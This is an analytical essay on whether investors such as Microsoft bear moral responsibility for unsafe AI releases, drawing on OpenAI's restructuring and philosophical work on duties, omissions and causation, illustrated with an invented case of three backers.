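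- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the mission or in who controls the business.

In return, Bonta told Fortune (2025), his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The transaction closed on 28 October.

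Microsoft and the attorneys general could each obstruct the same transaction under the same deadline. Microsoft obtained uncapped returns, a large order for its cloud and a longer licence, while the attorneys general obtained a committee that can stop a release. Microsoft could also have asked for safety conditions, but there is no published account of it doing so. In its defence, a backer may reasonably leave such conditions to public authorities that are already negotiating them, as the attorneys general were.

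Critics disagree about how much the conditions are worth. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but a step down from the earlier structure, in which the non-profit managed the business. It faulted the mission-only rule for leaving out other subjects on which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying, and raised concern that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

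Not For Private Gain also found that investors have kept a limited power to remove directors. Shareholders can remove members of the business's board by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months without the Foundation. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders could reach two-thirds only with the support of Microsoft, which cannot choose a director itself.

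### Service, rivals, money and safety

Microsoft acted in November 2023 partly to maintain continuity of service, since its customers depended on OpenAI's models and it needed to reassure them. Nadella testified that he was also trying to stop Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a competitor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. In an earlier deposition he had called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than losing the whole team to competitors.

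In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration didn't go ahead. The Competition and Markets Authority blacked out many of the details to protect business secrets, so it is unclear whether Microsoft objected. Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make a deal with Apple, which wanted to build ChatGPT into its devices.

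SoftBank's condition and most of Microsoft's terms in 2025 were about returns. Microsoft had also used its funding to seek returns before the crisis. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told staff they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. In January 2023 Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. That same month Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". A few weeks earlier, two members of OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

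A revenue target gives staff a reason to launch sooner, though it does not show that anyone released an unsafe product. If Microsoft bears some responsibility for OpenAI's pace, the target may be better evidence of that than anything that happened in November 2023.

The trial exhibits and testimony described here, the British regulator's decision and SoftBank's announcements contain no case of a backer asking OpenAI to do more for safety, whether by slowing down, testing for longer or holding back a product. The closest example predates Microsoft's investment. In early 2018 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told colleagues that he had suggested to Brockman a joint project on "extending human intellect with AI", as opposed to building systems that beat people. He didn't sense much interest. Horvitz was proposing a different kind of research, which is not quite the same as asking for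 caution.

The public record may be missing messages in which Microsoft urged caution. Musk's lawyers had no reason to introduce messages that made Microsoft look careful. Microsoft's lawyers did, but the judge had warned both sides not to make the trial about the dangers of AI, according to Redmond Magazine's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*. The British regulator was studying competition, so it may not have looked for such messages. Microsoft may also have urged caution in its regular meetings with OpenAI, or on their joint Deployment Safety Board, without leaving a public record. Still, the recorded messages from when Microsoft's executives had the most influence over OpenAI were about other subjects.

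### Control or contractual rights

Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had great influence over OpenAI's non-profit board without any formal role in its governance. They could point to the messages about directors and to an interview in which Nadella said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Microsoft's right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure strengthens the case that it controlled OpenAI in practice, because OpenAI could not raise money on normal terms without such a change.

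Nadella said the remark was about technology. He testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmond Magazine, which cited The Wall Street Journal. On this reading, Microsoft was a large customer and investor that protected its own customers when its supplier seemed about to collapse. Microsoft did not hide its commercial motive. Nadella told the court that the funding had never been charity, and Wetter put Microsoft's revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz. OpenAI's behaviour also supports this reading, since its board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft, and the company later found new investors and bought computing from other suppliers.

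The Competition and Markets Authority distinguished between influencing a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, and determining it. It concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree" of influence over OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. This seems the best-supported view, but the regulator was assessing only commercial policy as it stood in March 2025, and it gave weight to changes made that January that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing. Microsoft may therefore have been closer to control in 2023.

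An investor does not need control to be responsible for a risk it could have reduced. But Microsoft's success in November 2023 is a poor guide to what it could have done for safety. The job offer worked because Altman and most of the staff wanted what Microsoft wanted. If Microsoft had demanded that OpenAI delay a profitable product and the staff had disagreed, an offer to hire them would have been useless, and Microsoft would have had to use its money or its computing instead. The regulator found that control over computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on OpenAI. That pressure could have worked without the staff's support, at least until OpenAI began to buy computing from others.

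## Whether the power to prevent harm creates a duty to use it

Whether Microsoft ought to have used its control over OpenAI's computing to press for more caution is a moral question. The simplest argument that it should have starts from its capacity to prevent harm. Applied to any investor in an AI lab, it goes like this:

1. The lab is about to do something that puts other people at risk of serious harm.
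2. The investor can make that harm less likely by intervening.
3. Intervening would cost the investor little compared with the harm it could expect to prevent.
4. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at comparatively little cost ought to do so.
5. So the investor ought to intervene.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first three are factual claims, and the second is often false for an investor with a tiny stake. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which is a moral claim.

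The argument also doesn't show that a powerful investor bears more responsibility than a passive one. To conclude that, we have to add that a duty gets stronger as the amount of harm someone can prevent with a given sacrifice increases. This is plausible but not obvious, because someone who could save ten people and someone who could save one would both do wrong by walking away.

### Singer, Miller and Young

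The fourth premise is a version of a principle that the philosopher Peter Singer defended in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which holds that people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". In Singer's example, an adult who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer also offered a weaker version, which applies only if the rescuer would give up nothing morally significant. The weaker version is enough for many cases involving investors, since a large cloud company that lost a few million dollars by objecting to a release would hardly have made a moral sacrifice.

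Singer thought that a person who could save a child drowning in a pond had the same duty to do so whether they were alone or one of many who could help. On this view, investors can't excuse their inaction by pointing out that other shareholders did nothing either, but there is also no reason to single out investors among all the people who could prevent the harm.

The political theorist David Miller asked in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) who should put a bad situation right when several people could. He called this duty "remedial responsibility". Capacity is one basis for choosing, but on its own it ignores how the situation came about. If one bather pushes another into a river, the pusher should go in first, even if a stronger swimmer is standing on the bank. Miller therefore also considered who caused the harm, who was morally to blame for it and who belonged to the same community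 as the victim. Any of these connections can make someone responsible, and where several people have them, the person with the strongest connection should generally act.

In the hypothetical case of a lab that cuts its safety tests short, Miller's approach would assign responsibility first to the lab's managers, because they made the decision. The investors' capacity to correct the decision becomes important when the managers refuse to do so. The investors' duty is then a backup, but they can still be to blame if they fail to act after everyone else has failed.

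Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, was concerned with harms that have no single culprit. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argued that everyone who takes part in the social processes behind an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. Her best-known example was sweatshop labour, which depends on the ordinary behaviour of factory owners, brands and shoppers. To work out what each of them should do, she suggested looking at four things:

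- power, meaning how much influence someone has over the process
- privilege, meaning how much they gain from it
- interest, meaning how much they stand to gain from changing it
- collective ability, meaning how easily they can act through an existing group

Competition between AI labs looks like one of Young's processes. A lab that fears a rival will release first has a reason to shorten its tests, and no lab can remove that pressure alone. Investors with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic have some influence over two of the competitors. They also profit from the race, while the public has a strong interest in slowing it down but little power to do so. On Young's view, such investors have a large share of the responsibility for changing how labs compete. She meant a responsibility for the future, though, and did not think that everyone who has it is guilty of wrongdoing.

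### The dispute over corporate influence

Specialists in business and human rights have already debated at length whether influence creates duties. In 2000 the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code for companies, asked its members to follow its principles within their "sphere of influence". The Compact depicted this sphere as a set of concentric circles, with employees in the middle and governments at the edge. In 2003, draft UN rules used the same idea to define what companies would be obliged to do.

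John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, rejected this use of the idea, even though he had been the Compact's main drafter. In *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, Ruggie (2008) distinguished two meanings of "influence". One is impact, where a company's own activities or relationships cause harm. The other is leverage over someone else who is causing the harm or could prevent it. He thought companies were responsible for their impact, but that leverage mattered only in particular circumstances.

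Philosophers commonly accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ruggie objected that basing responsibility on leverage assumes the reverse, that "can implies ought", and would make companies answer for harms they had not contributed to. He also feared that a government could neglect its duties in the hope that public pressure would force a rich company to take them over. In 2010 he added that a large company in a small, poor country might do the work of government without democratic legitimacy. He did not object to companies using their leverage voluntarily.

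Ruggie's worry about manipulation applies to AI labs too. Managers who know that an investor can veto a release may test less carefully because they expect the investor to catch their mistakes.

Ruggie's main argument is less useful to investors than it seems, because it applies only to companies that have not contributed to the harm. Backer T could hardly claim not to have contributed, since it supplies the computing on which the lab trains and runs the model. Even a passive fund has contributed if the lab spent the fund's money. The argument best suits an investor that bought its shares from another shareholder, because none of that investor's money reached the lab.

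In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, the legal scholar Stepan Wood (2012) tried to answer Ruggie without claiming that power always creates a duty. He agreed that a prosperous Canadian company with no links to Cambodia does not owe help to Cambodian children simply because it could help them. But he argued that leverage can be one of several conditions that together create a duty. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to save a drowning baby, so the ability to swim helps create the duty and is not just a means of carrying it out.

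Wood set four conditions for a company to have a duty to use its leverage:

- The company has a morally significant connection to the people suffering the harm or to those causing it.
- It can make an appreciable difference, alone or together with others.
- It can do so at a modest cost.
- The threat to human rights is substantial.

The duty gets stronger as the connection, the leverage and the threat increase, and weaker as the burden of acting grows. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a company that does so and fails has still met it. Because Wood's first condition excludes most strangers, he could ask more of the companies that remain. A passer-by has to help only in an emergency and when the burden is small, whereas a company with a close connection may have to act when the threat is less urgent, success is less certain and the burden is somewhat greater.

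Wood also thought that a company's duty to use its leverage could never require it to close, but that its duty not to contribute to harm might. So if supplying the computing power counts as contributing to a dangerous release, T cannot excuse itself just by showing that stopping would cost more than a modest sum.

By the time Wood's article appeared, Ruggie had moved partway towards the same position. His Guiding Principles of 2011 asked companies to try to prevent harms "directly linked" to their operations, products or services by a business relationship, "even if they have not contributed to those impacts". Such a company should use any leverage it has and, if it has none, look for ways to get some. Wood read this as a modest form of leverage-based responsibility, but complained that Ruggie had not explained what made a link direct. He also thought the wording might leave out connections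 that run through several suppliers. They therefore disagreed mostly about how close a company has to be to a harm, and much less about whether leverage matters.

The business ethicist Florian Wettstein made a stronger claim about powerful companies that keep quiet. His *The Duty to Protect* discusses the corporate sponsors of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, whom campaigners had accused of "silent complicity" in the killings in Darfur because they did not challenge China over its support for the Sudanese government. Wettstein thought a company's silence became complicity when it knew about an abuse and had enough influence that speaking out could reasonably be expected to affect the abuser, because its silence then amounted to moral approval. He did not think silence out of fear implied approval. *Silence as Complicity* (2012) argues that companies with this knowledge and influence have a responsibility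 to put pressure on abusive governments.

Ruggie's review of international criminal law gives some support to the idea that the power to prevent harm creates a duty to use it. Tribunals had convicted people who were silently present at or near a crime, but all of them had some kind of superior status, and their presence was only one of the reasons for convicting them. He thought a company was unlikely to be legally liable for mere presence.

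Wettstein's account fits some investors better than others. If Amazon sells a new Claude model on its cloud, customers may well assume that Amazon considers the model safe enough. Nobody would draw that conclusion from the silence of a fund with 0.1% of the shares. But suppose Backer S has a veto the public doesn't know about, and the lab's managers know that S never comments on releases. Nobody would then take its silence as approval, even though S could have stopped the release. Wood's account better explains why S may have done wrong, because it depends on what S could have prevented, not on how others understood its silence.

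### Regulators, employees and rival labs

People other than investors can also stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back, and the attorneys general obtained a way to halt releases. In the hypothetical case, the rival lab could remove the managers' reason for hurrying by postponing its own launch. If the power to prevent harm is enough to create a duty, all of them have one, and some of their duties may be stronger than an investor's.

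Singer could accept this, since a long list of people with a duty doesn't show that anyone is on it by mistake. That reply successfully defends the numbered argument, which was meant to show that a capable investor ought to act. This can be true even if a capable regulator ought to act too. But the argument gives no reason to think that investors have a special responsibility, and it doesn't settle who should act first. A defender can try to shorten the list by also considering connection, burden and benefit.

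S owns part of the lab and chose to take on a right to intervene. T chose to supply the lab. A regulator's connection comes from public office, and the engineers built the model. The rival is a harder case. In one of Wood's examples, a Norwegian oil company has no duty to protest against a death sentence in a part of Nigeria where it does no business, provided that the case has nothing to do with the company or the oil industry. But the rival sells the same kind of product as the lab, and its launch date is the reason the lab is rushing. The rival therefore seems to have some connection to the release, so requiring a connection excludes distant strangers but not competitors.

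The parties differ more clearly in what they would lose by acting. An engineer who refuses to work on the release could lose a salary and unvested shares, while S would risk only part of its return. S therefore has a stronger duty than most engineers, though not necessarily a stronger one than a researcher the lab needs too much to dismiss. A regulator would lose little personally by intervening, but can act only if the law gives it the power.

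Because investors benefit from the lab, there is a reason to expect more of them than of regulators, but not more than of the lab's founders or employees who own shares, who also benefit.

These conditions make investors stronger candidates for the duty than most outsiders, but there is no agreed way to weigh one condition against another. S might have the closest connection, T might have benefited most, and a regulator might be able to act most easily. The political philosopher Thom Brooks argued in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's procedure for choosing who should help, which involves this kind of weighing, could excuse states from remedying suffering they had caused. Similarly, if critics concentrate on a rich investor because it could act easily, the managers who cut the tests may escape blame.

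The conditions also do not show that an investor would use its power well. Microsoft objected to two possible OpenAI directors because of their links to its competitors. An investor with a duty to prevent harm can use that duty as a pretext for protecting its business, and the public does not elect its executives.

### Putting numbers on the three investors

Invented figures make it easier to see how much the investors' duties depend on their power. Suppose that releasing the model without the remaining tests carries a 2% chance of an accident that would do $6 billion of damage to people outside the lab, and that finishing the tests would halve that chance. Finishing them would then prevent 0.02 × 0.5 × $6 billion, or $60 million, of expected harm. If the delay costs the lab and its customers $10 million, a successful intervention is worth $50 million.

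Each investor should multiply that $50 million by its chance of success and compare the result with its own cost of intervening, such as lawyers' fees, lost business or a worse relationship with the lab.

| Intervention | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Cost to the investor | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S vetoes the release | 95% | $47.5 million | $5 million | $42.5 million |
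| T threatens to withhold extra computing | 30% | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| P writes to the board | 0.1% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

All three interventions are worth making, even the small fund's letter. P's intervention has an expected benefit of five times its cost, whereas T's has only one and a half times. But T could substantially improve the public's chance of avoiding the accident, while P could improve it only very slightly. The difference between benefit and cost is therefore a better guide to the strength of a duty than the ratio, and by that measure S has by far the strongest duty.

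S's stronger duty depends on having a veto that works. Suppose the contract lets S block only "changes to the company's business", and the lab's lawyers argue that a new model is not such a change. S's chance of success falls to 20%, and a legal fight raises its cost to $8 million. The expected benefit of its veto is now $10 million, only $2 million more than the cost. Suppose also that the lab's computing contract with T is due for renewal next week, and the lab needs more capacity to serve the new model's users. T's chance of success rises to 70%, while its cost stays at $10 million. Its expected benefit is $35 million, $25 million more than the cost, so T now has a much stronger duty than S, even though T has no vote.

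In general, T has the stronger duty when its advantage in the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its extra cost. If S kept its 95% chance and $5 million cost, T would have the stronger duty only if it were almost certain to succeed and its cost were much lower than $10 million. But clear vetoes over releases are rare, so in practice the investor with the strongest duty may often be a supplier.

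T's duty also depends on what it expects S to do, because T's threat is useful only if S doesn't veto the release or the veto fails. With the figures in the table, if T thinks there is more than about a 35% chance that S will try to use its veto, the expected benefit of the threat falls below its $10 million cost. S can't excuse itself in the same way, because even if it were sure that T would make its threat, the veto would still add about $33 million of expected benefit for $5 million. The danger is that T will not make its threat because S has a veto, and S will then fail to use it.

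The calculation counts lost profit as a cost, so the more T stands to gain from a hasty release, the weaker its duty to object appears to be. That seems backwards. T has no fair claim to money it can earn only by exposing other people to a risk they have not accepted, so there is a good case for leaving lost profit out. Suppose that $8 million of T's $10 million cost is profit it would lose because the model goes on sale later. Without that $8 million, T's cost drops to $2 million, and its expected benefit exceeds its cost by $13 million instead of $5 million.

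If the possible accident is large enough, the investors' costs hardly affect the result. With damage of $600 billion instead of $6 billion, T's threat would have an expected benefit of about $1.8 billion, so by this calculation T should make the threat even if it lost $1 billion by doing so. Singer's principle might require that sacrifice, but Wood's leverage-based duty would probably require much less, because the cost is no longer modest. The calculation also depends on the 2% chance of an accident, which nobody can measure reliably. Investors could raise that figure to justify almost any intervention if they wanted to harm a competing lab, or lower it if they wanted the release to go ahead.

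## When leaving a veto or a vote unused is culpable

As long as its veto works, Backer S has the strongest duty to act in the invented case. But people who fail in a duty are not always to blame. A surgeon who misses an operation because of a car crash has failed a patient without doing anything wrong. To judge S, we need to know why it didn't use its power, as well as how much power it had.

### Five ways to let a release go ahead

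Suppose S also has a vote when the lab's main investors decide whether to release the model. S can then allow the release in at least five ways.

| What S does | Act or omission | How this can help the release |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for it | Act | Adds to the majority and tells the others that S approves |
| Abstains | Omission | May reduce the number of votes the supporters need |
| Leaves its veto unused | Omission | The release goes ahead by default |
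| Never puts the unfinished tests on the agenda | Omission, unless S removes an item that someone else put there | The other voters may not know there is anything to decide |
| Leaves before the vote | Leaving is an act, but not voting is an omission | Works like abstaining, unless too few people remain for a valid vote |

An investor might leave its veto unused deliberately, after a long discussion, or inadvertently, because no one read the lab's notice. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, gives abstaining from a vote as an example of an intentional omission and contrasts it with forgetting to buy milk on the way home.

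Forgetting isn't always an excuse. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, discusses an earlier case of Clarke's in which Sam promises to babysit and then forgets. Clarke thinks Sam is responsible for not turning up because he is responsible for forgetting. S would be in much the same position if its own lawyers had written a deadline for objections into the contract and it missed that deadline.

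Whether S acts or omits can depend on how its veto is worded. Under one contract, the lab may release the model unless S objects within ten days. Under another, the lab must wait until S signs a consent form. S allows the release by doing nothing in the first case and by signing in the second, but it has the same power and information in both. It would be strange if S deserved more blame only because its contract required a signature.

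McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, describes a similar signature. A woman has a heart attack in hospital, and a doctor is on his way to restart her heart. Her husband signs a "do not resuscitate" form, so the doctor doesn't treat her and she dies. Signing is an act, but McGrath thinks the husband only allows his wife to die. A person can also do harm by not acting. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Foot and others therefore separate whether someone acted from whether they did harm or allowed it.

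### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she held that an agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to the sequence or failing to stop it. On her account, if S votes for the release, it helps to do any harm that follows, because the vote is part of the decision that starts the sequence. If S leaves its veto unused, it allows the harm. Signing a consent form probably also counts as allowing harm, because it removes an obstacle to a release that the managers have already chosen.

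Fiona Woollard develops Foot's account by asking whether an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from a person's behaviour to the harm. A fact about what someone didn't do is normally only a background condition, so the person merely allows the harm. The exception is when the missing thing is a barrier that belonged to the victim. If a landowner knocks down a village's flood wall, the missing wall is part of how the landowner harms the villagers. S's veto belongs to S, so on Woollard's account S only allows harm by leaving it unused.

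Woollard also explains why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if other people must not damage them and we have some freedom not to put them at other people's service. This reasoning protects someone who refuses to give up a kidney much better than it protects S, because having to send a letter about a company they chose to invest in doesn't make anyone's life less their own.

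Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds his cousin unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Most people think Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. Warren Quinn replied that doing harm can be harder to justify than allowing it without being more blameworthy when neither is justified. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's.

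Quinn's reply applies well to investors. If the new model would help doctors treat patients during an epidemic, that might justify S in not intervening, even if it would not justify the managers in cutting the tests short. If S did not intervene only because it wanted the revenue, it would lack that justification and might be as much to blame as an investor that voted for the release.

Quinn also thought that a person can do harm by failing to act when the harm serves their own plans. In his example, you are on a train to rescue some drowning people when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on because you want to reach your destination. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, because you are using the train's motion for your own purpose. An investor that leaves its veto unused because it wants the profits from an early launch seems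 similar to the passenger. One difference is that managers make their own decisions, so the investor is using the managers' wrongdoing, and the managers remain responsible for it.

S may also have helped create the danger. Suppose someone has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person about to drink from it. Most people think the poisoner ought to give the warning, even if the time could be spent saving five strangers from drowning. S's investment was not like poisoning a teapot, since S had no reason to expect that the managers would cut the tests. But if S's money helped build the model, S has more reason to intervene than a bystander with the same veto.

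### The gardener and the Queen

If there is an accident after the release, can S's silence be one of its causes? Philosophers often discuss this kind of question using the example of a gardener who fails to water some plants, which then die. Most people would say the gardener's failure killed them. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but nobody thinks she killed them.

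The usual test of whether an omission caused a harm is whether the harm would still have happened if the missing action had been taken. David Lewis, who built his theory of causation on this kind of test, wanted it to cover cases like a gardener's failure to water the plants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. But the test also makes the Queen a cause of the plants' deaths, along with everyone else who could have watered them. We can avoid this by denying that omissions are ever causes, but then the gardener didn't cause the deaths either. Helen Beebee accepts this kind of result in *Causing and Nothingness*. She treats causation as a relation between events, so a failure to close the fire doors cannot be a cause of a fire, even if common sense suggests otherwise.

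McGrath calls this choice a dilemma. In her version, Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, while Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Lewis thought that Carlos's failure was a cause that nobody would normally bother to mention. McGrath objects that people sincerely deny that it was a cause, rather than just leave it unmentioned.

McGrath tries several ways of separating Barry from Carlos:

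- The cause could be the failure of the person most likely to have saved the plant. But suppose Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water it because he wants it to die, and a neighbour nearly walks past and notices it drooping. The neighbour came closer to saving the plant, but Larry's failure is the cause.
- The cause could be the failure of someone who had a moral duty. But an alarm clock that fails to ring can cause someone to be late, and clocks have no duties.
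- The cause could be the failure of whoever we would reasonably expect to act. But Larry could plant evidence that innocent Iris was going to water the plant, and this would not make Iris's failure a cause.

McGrath argues that an omission causes a harm when it would have been normal for the missing action to prevent it. "Normal" here means what ought to happen by some standard that applies to the situation, which may not be what usually happens. The standard can come from a promise, the purpose of a machine, a biological function or even a habit. One standard is enough, so Larry's promise makes his failure a cause, even though breaking promises is normal for him.

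By this test, the gardener's failure is a cause because of his job, while no such standard applies to the Queen. If a contract gave S a veto over unsafe releases, S's failure to use it would also be a cause. A habit might be enough too. In another of McGrath's examples, Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, and when he forgets, his failure causes the plant's death. Similarly, if S had reviewed every earlier release, its failure to review this one could be a cause of the accident.

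An investor that has never reviewed a release seems to have a reason not to start, because a habit of reviewing them would create a standard it could then be held to. But other standards may still apply to it, such as one set by a promise to its clients that it checks how the companies it invests in manage risk.

It also means that we cannot prove S had a duty by first showing that its silence caused the accident, because to show that, we would already have to know what S ought to have done by some standard. Being a cause also doesn't make S blameworthy. If Alice goes on holiday without arranging for anyone to water her plant, she causes its death, but McGrath sees nothing morally wrong in that.

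McGrath's answer remains controversial. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that norm-based theories fail for mechanisms that produce a result by stopping something that would have prevented it. In many guns, for example, pulling the trigger removes a barrier that kept the gun from firing. But the judgement about the gardener and the Queen is much more certain than any theory of it, and investors' responsibility depends mainly on the duty behind that judgement.

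Counting S's silence as a cause would not make the managers less responsible. Andrew Simester, a legal theorist whose account Stark (2025) examines in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, holds that an omission can cause a result, but that one person's failure to prevent it cannot relieve another of causal responsibility.

### A test of culpability

S is to blame for leaving its power unused if it meets five conditions:

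1. **Power.** S had a real chance of stopping or delaying the release if it had tried.
2. **Duty.** S had a duty to use that power to protect people outside the lab.
3. **Knowledge.** S knew, or should have known, that the release was dangerous.
4. **Cost.** S could have intervened at a cost it would be fair to ask it to bear.
5. **No excuse.** Nothing else explains S's failure in a way that removes the blame.

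Criminal law also treats duty as a separate condition. Kleinig, in *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act*, explains that Anglo-American law punishes a failure to act only if the person already had a legal duty to do so. A stranger who watches a child drown may therefore commit no crime. According to *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission*, the duty in English law can come from a close family relationship, voluntarily taking on responsibility or having created the danger. The last two sources have moral counterparts for investors. S takes on responsibility if it assures the lab's customers that it reviews every release, and it may have helped to create the danger by funding the model.

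Suppose that the partner at S in charge of the investment reads the lab's test report, sees that half the results are missing, and lets the ten days for objecting run out because she wants a successful launch to show S's clients. By the earlier figures, S's veto was very likely to work, and the loss to S from using it was small compared with the harm it could have prevented. S also owned part of the lab and had helped to pay for the model, so it was closely enough connected to have a duty. S meets all five conditions and is to blame even if no accident follows.

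Small changes to the facts can clear S. If the managers had sent S a forged report showing that the tests were complete, S would not have known about the danger and would be to blame only if its ignorance was culpable. If S had asked for two more weeks of testing, and the managers had agreed in writing but released the model anyway, S would have a good excuse. S would have a weaker excuse if its partner had fallen ill on the last day, because a large investor can appoint a deputy.

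Each omission in the table can be culpable under this test, but we can also learn more about S from some of them. An investor that leaves the room to keep its name off a decision probably knows that something is wrong with the decision. Keeping the missing tests off the agenda can be worse than abstaining, because it may also stop the other voters from using their own power. Abstaining is sometimes right. If S also owned part of the rival lab, it would profit from a delay, so it might reasonably leave the vote to others as long as it told them what it knew about the tests.

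An investor that votes for the release can be to blame even if it could not have stopped it. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to fire if the first hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin still killed him. Similarly, if S votes for a release it knows to be dangerous, it cannot defend its vote by pointing out that the motion would have passed without it.

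The fact that someone could not have prevented a result seems to excuse an omission more readily than an action, and philosophers have found it hard to explain why. One proposal is that actions cause such results and omissions do not. Philip Swenson argues in *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* that it fails.

### Vetoes that protect capital

Investors usually bargain for vetoes to protect their money, and founders agree to them on that understanding. An investor could therefore argue that it has no duty to use its veto for the public. If S blocked a release for the sake of strangers, it would be using its veto for a purpose the founders never accepted. They might reasonably feel tricked into making S their safety regulator.

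The strength of this objection depends on the wording of the contract. If S's veto covers only sales of the company and new shares, S has no power over the release, so it fails the first condition and doesn't need the objection. If the veto covers releases and the contract doesn't limit S's reasons for using it, S breaks no promise by using it for safety. The objection is strongest if the veto covers releases but S has promised to use it only to protect its investment. Even then, an accident that did $6 billion of damage could lead to lawsuits that destroyed the value of S's shares, so S could honestly say that it was using the veto to protect its money as well as the public.

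The original purpose of a power also matters less in an emergency. Someone who keeps a rope on a boat for mooring ought to throw it to a person drowning alongside. A veto differs from a rope because it is a power over other people, who granted it on certain terms. If S broke those terms, it would wrong the founders to some extent. But S has to weigh that wrong against the danger to the public, and it would rarely outweigh a serious risk to people's lives.

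Investors sometimes use protective rights for more than protecting their capital. When OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, the deal they reached included a large order for Microsoft's cloud services. An investor that has used a protective right to win business can hardly argue that using the same right for safety would be improper.

The objection does show that S has a weaker duty than someone whose job is to prevent harm. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt releases because public officials wanted a body that would use that power. If the committee knowingly let a dangerous model through, its members could not claim that their power was for something else. S has no such job, so the danger must be greater and the evidence clearer before S is to blame for staying silent. In the invented case, the danger is great enough. If the missing tests could only have caught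 embarrassing mistakes, S could reasonably have left the decision to the managers.

### Vetoes that would have failed

A strong formal veto may not work in practice. OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back after most of the staff threatened to leave. Similarly, if S vetoed the release, the lab's founders and engineers could move to another company and release a similar model there. S might say it cannot be blamed for failing to stop something it could not have stopped.

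John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's case "Sharks" helps to show when leaving a veto or a vote unused is culpable. John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could save the child, and decides not to bother. The child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza think he is not responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have done it. But Fischer points out that he may still be responsible for deciding not to try, and for not trying.

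An investor that learns after the release that the staff would have walked out is in John's position. It is not to blame for failing to stop the release, but it may be to blame for not trying, because at the time it had no reason to think its veto would fail. It would have a better excuse if it had known about the staff's plans before the decision and concluded that a veto was useless.

The threat of a walkout is even closer to a variant called "Penned-In Sharks". The sharks are in a pen, and a bad man will release them only if someone tries to save the child. Fischer and Ravizza think that John is responsible this time. They assess his responsibility by imagining that he swims out and the gate stays shut, as it actually did. Clarke disagrees. John would clearly not be responsible for failing to save the child if a shark would have broken the gate open when he entered the water, and Clarke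 sees no reason why it should matter that a man would have opened it instead.

Applying Fischer and Ravizza's reasoning to S would mean ignoring the walkout, because it never happened. Clarke's view is more useful for judging investors, since whether a veto would work depends partly on how the staff would be likely to react. But even if S is not responsible for the release on this view, the people who would have defeated its veto are still responsible for what they were ready to do. Otherwise, the managers could escape blame by making sure nobody could stop them.

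Clarke proposes that people are responsible for omitting something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. This explains a case called "Sloth", in which John again decides not to save the child. There are no sharks, but someone is monitoring his thoughts and would have stopped him from forming the intention to help, though the monitor never has to intervene. John is responsible because he would have succeeded if he had formed the intention. A company can have a similar internal obstacle. Suppose S's investment committee would never have agreed to a veto, but a veto would have worked if S had used it. S cannot excuse itself by saying that its committee would have refused.

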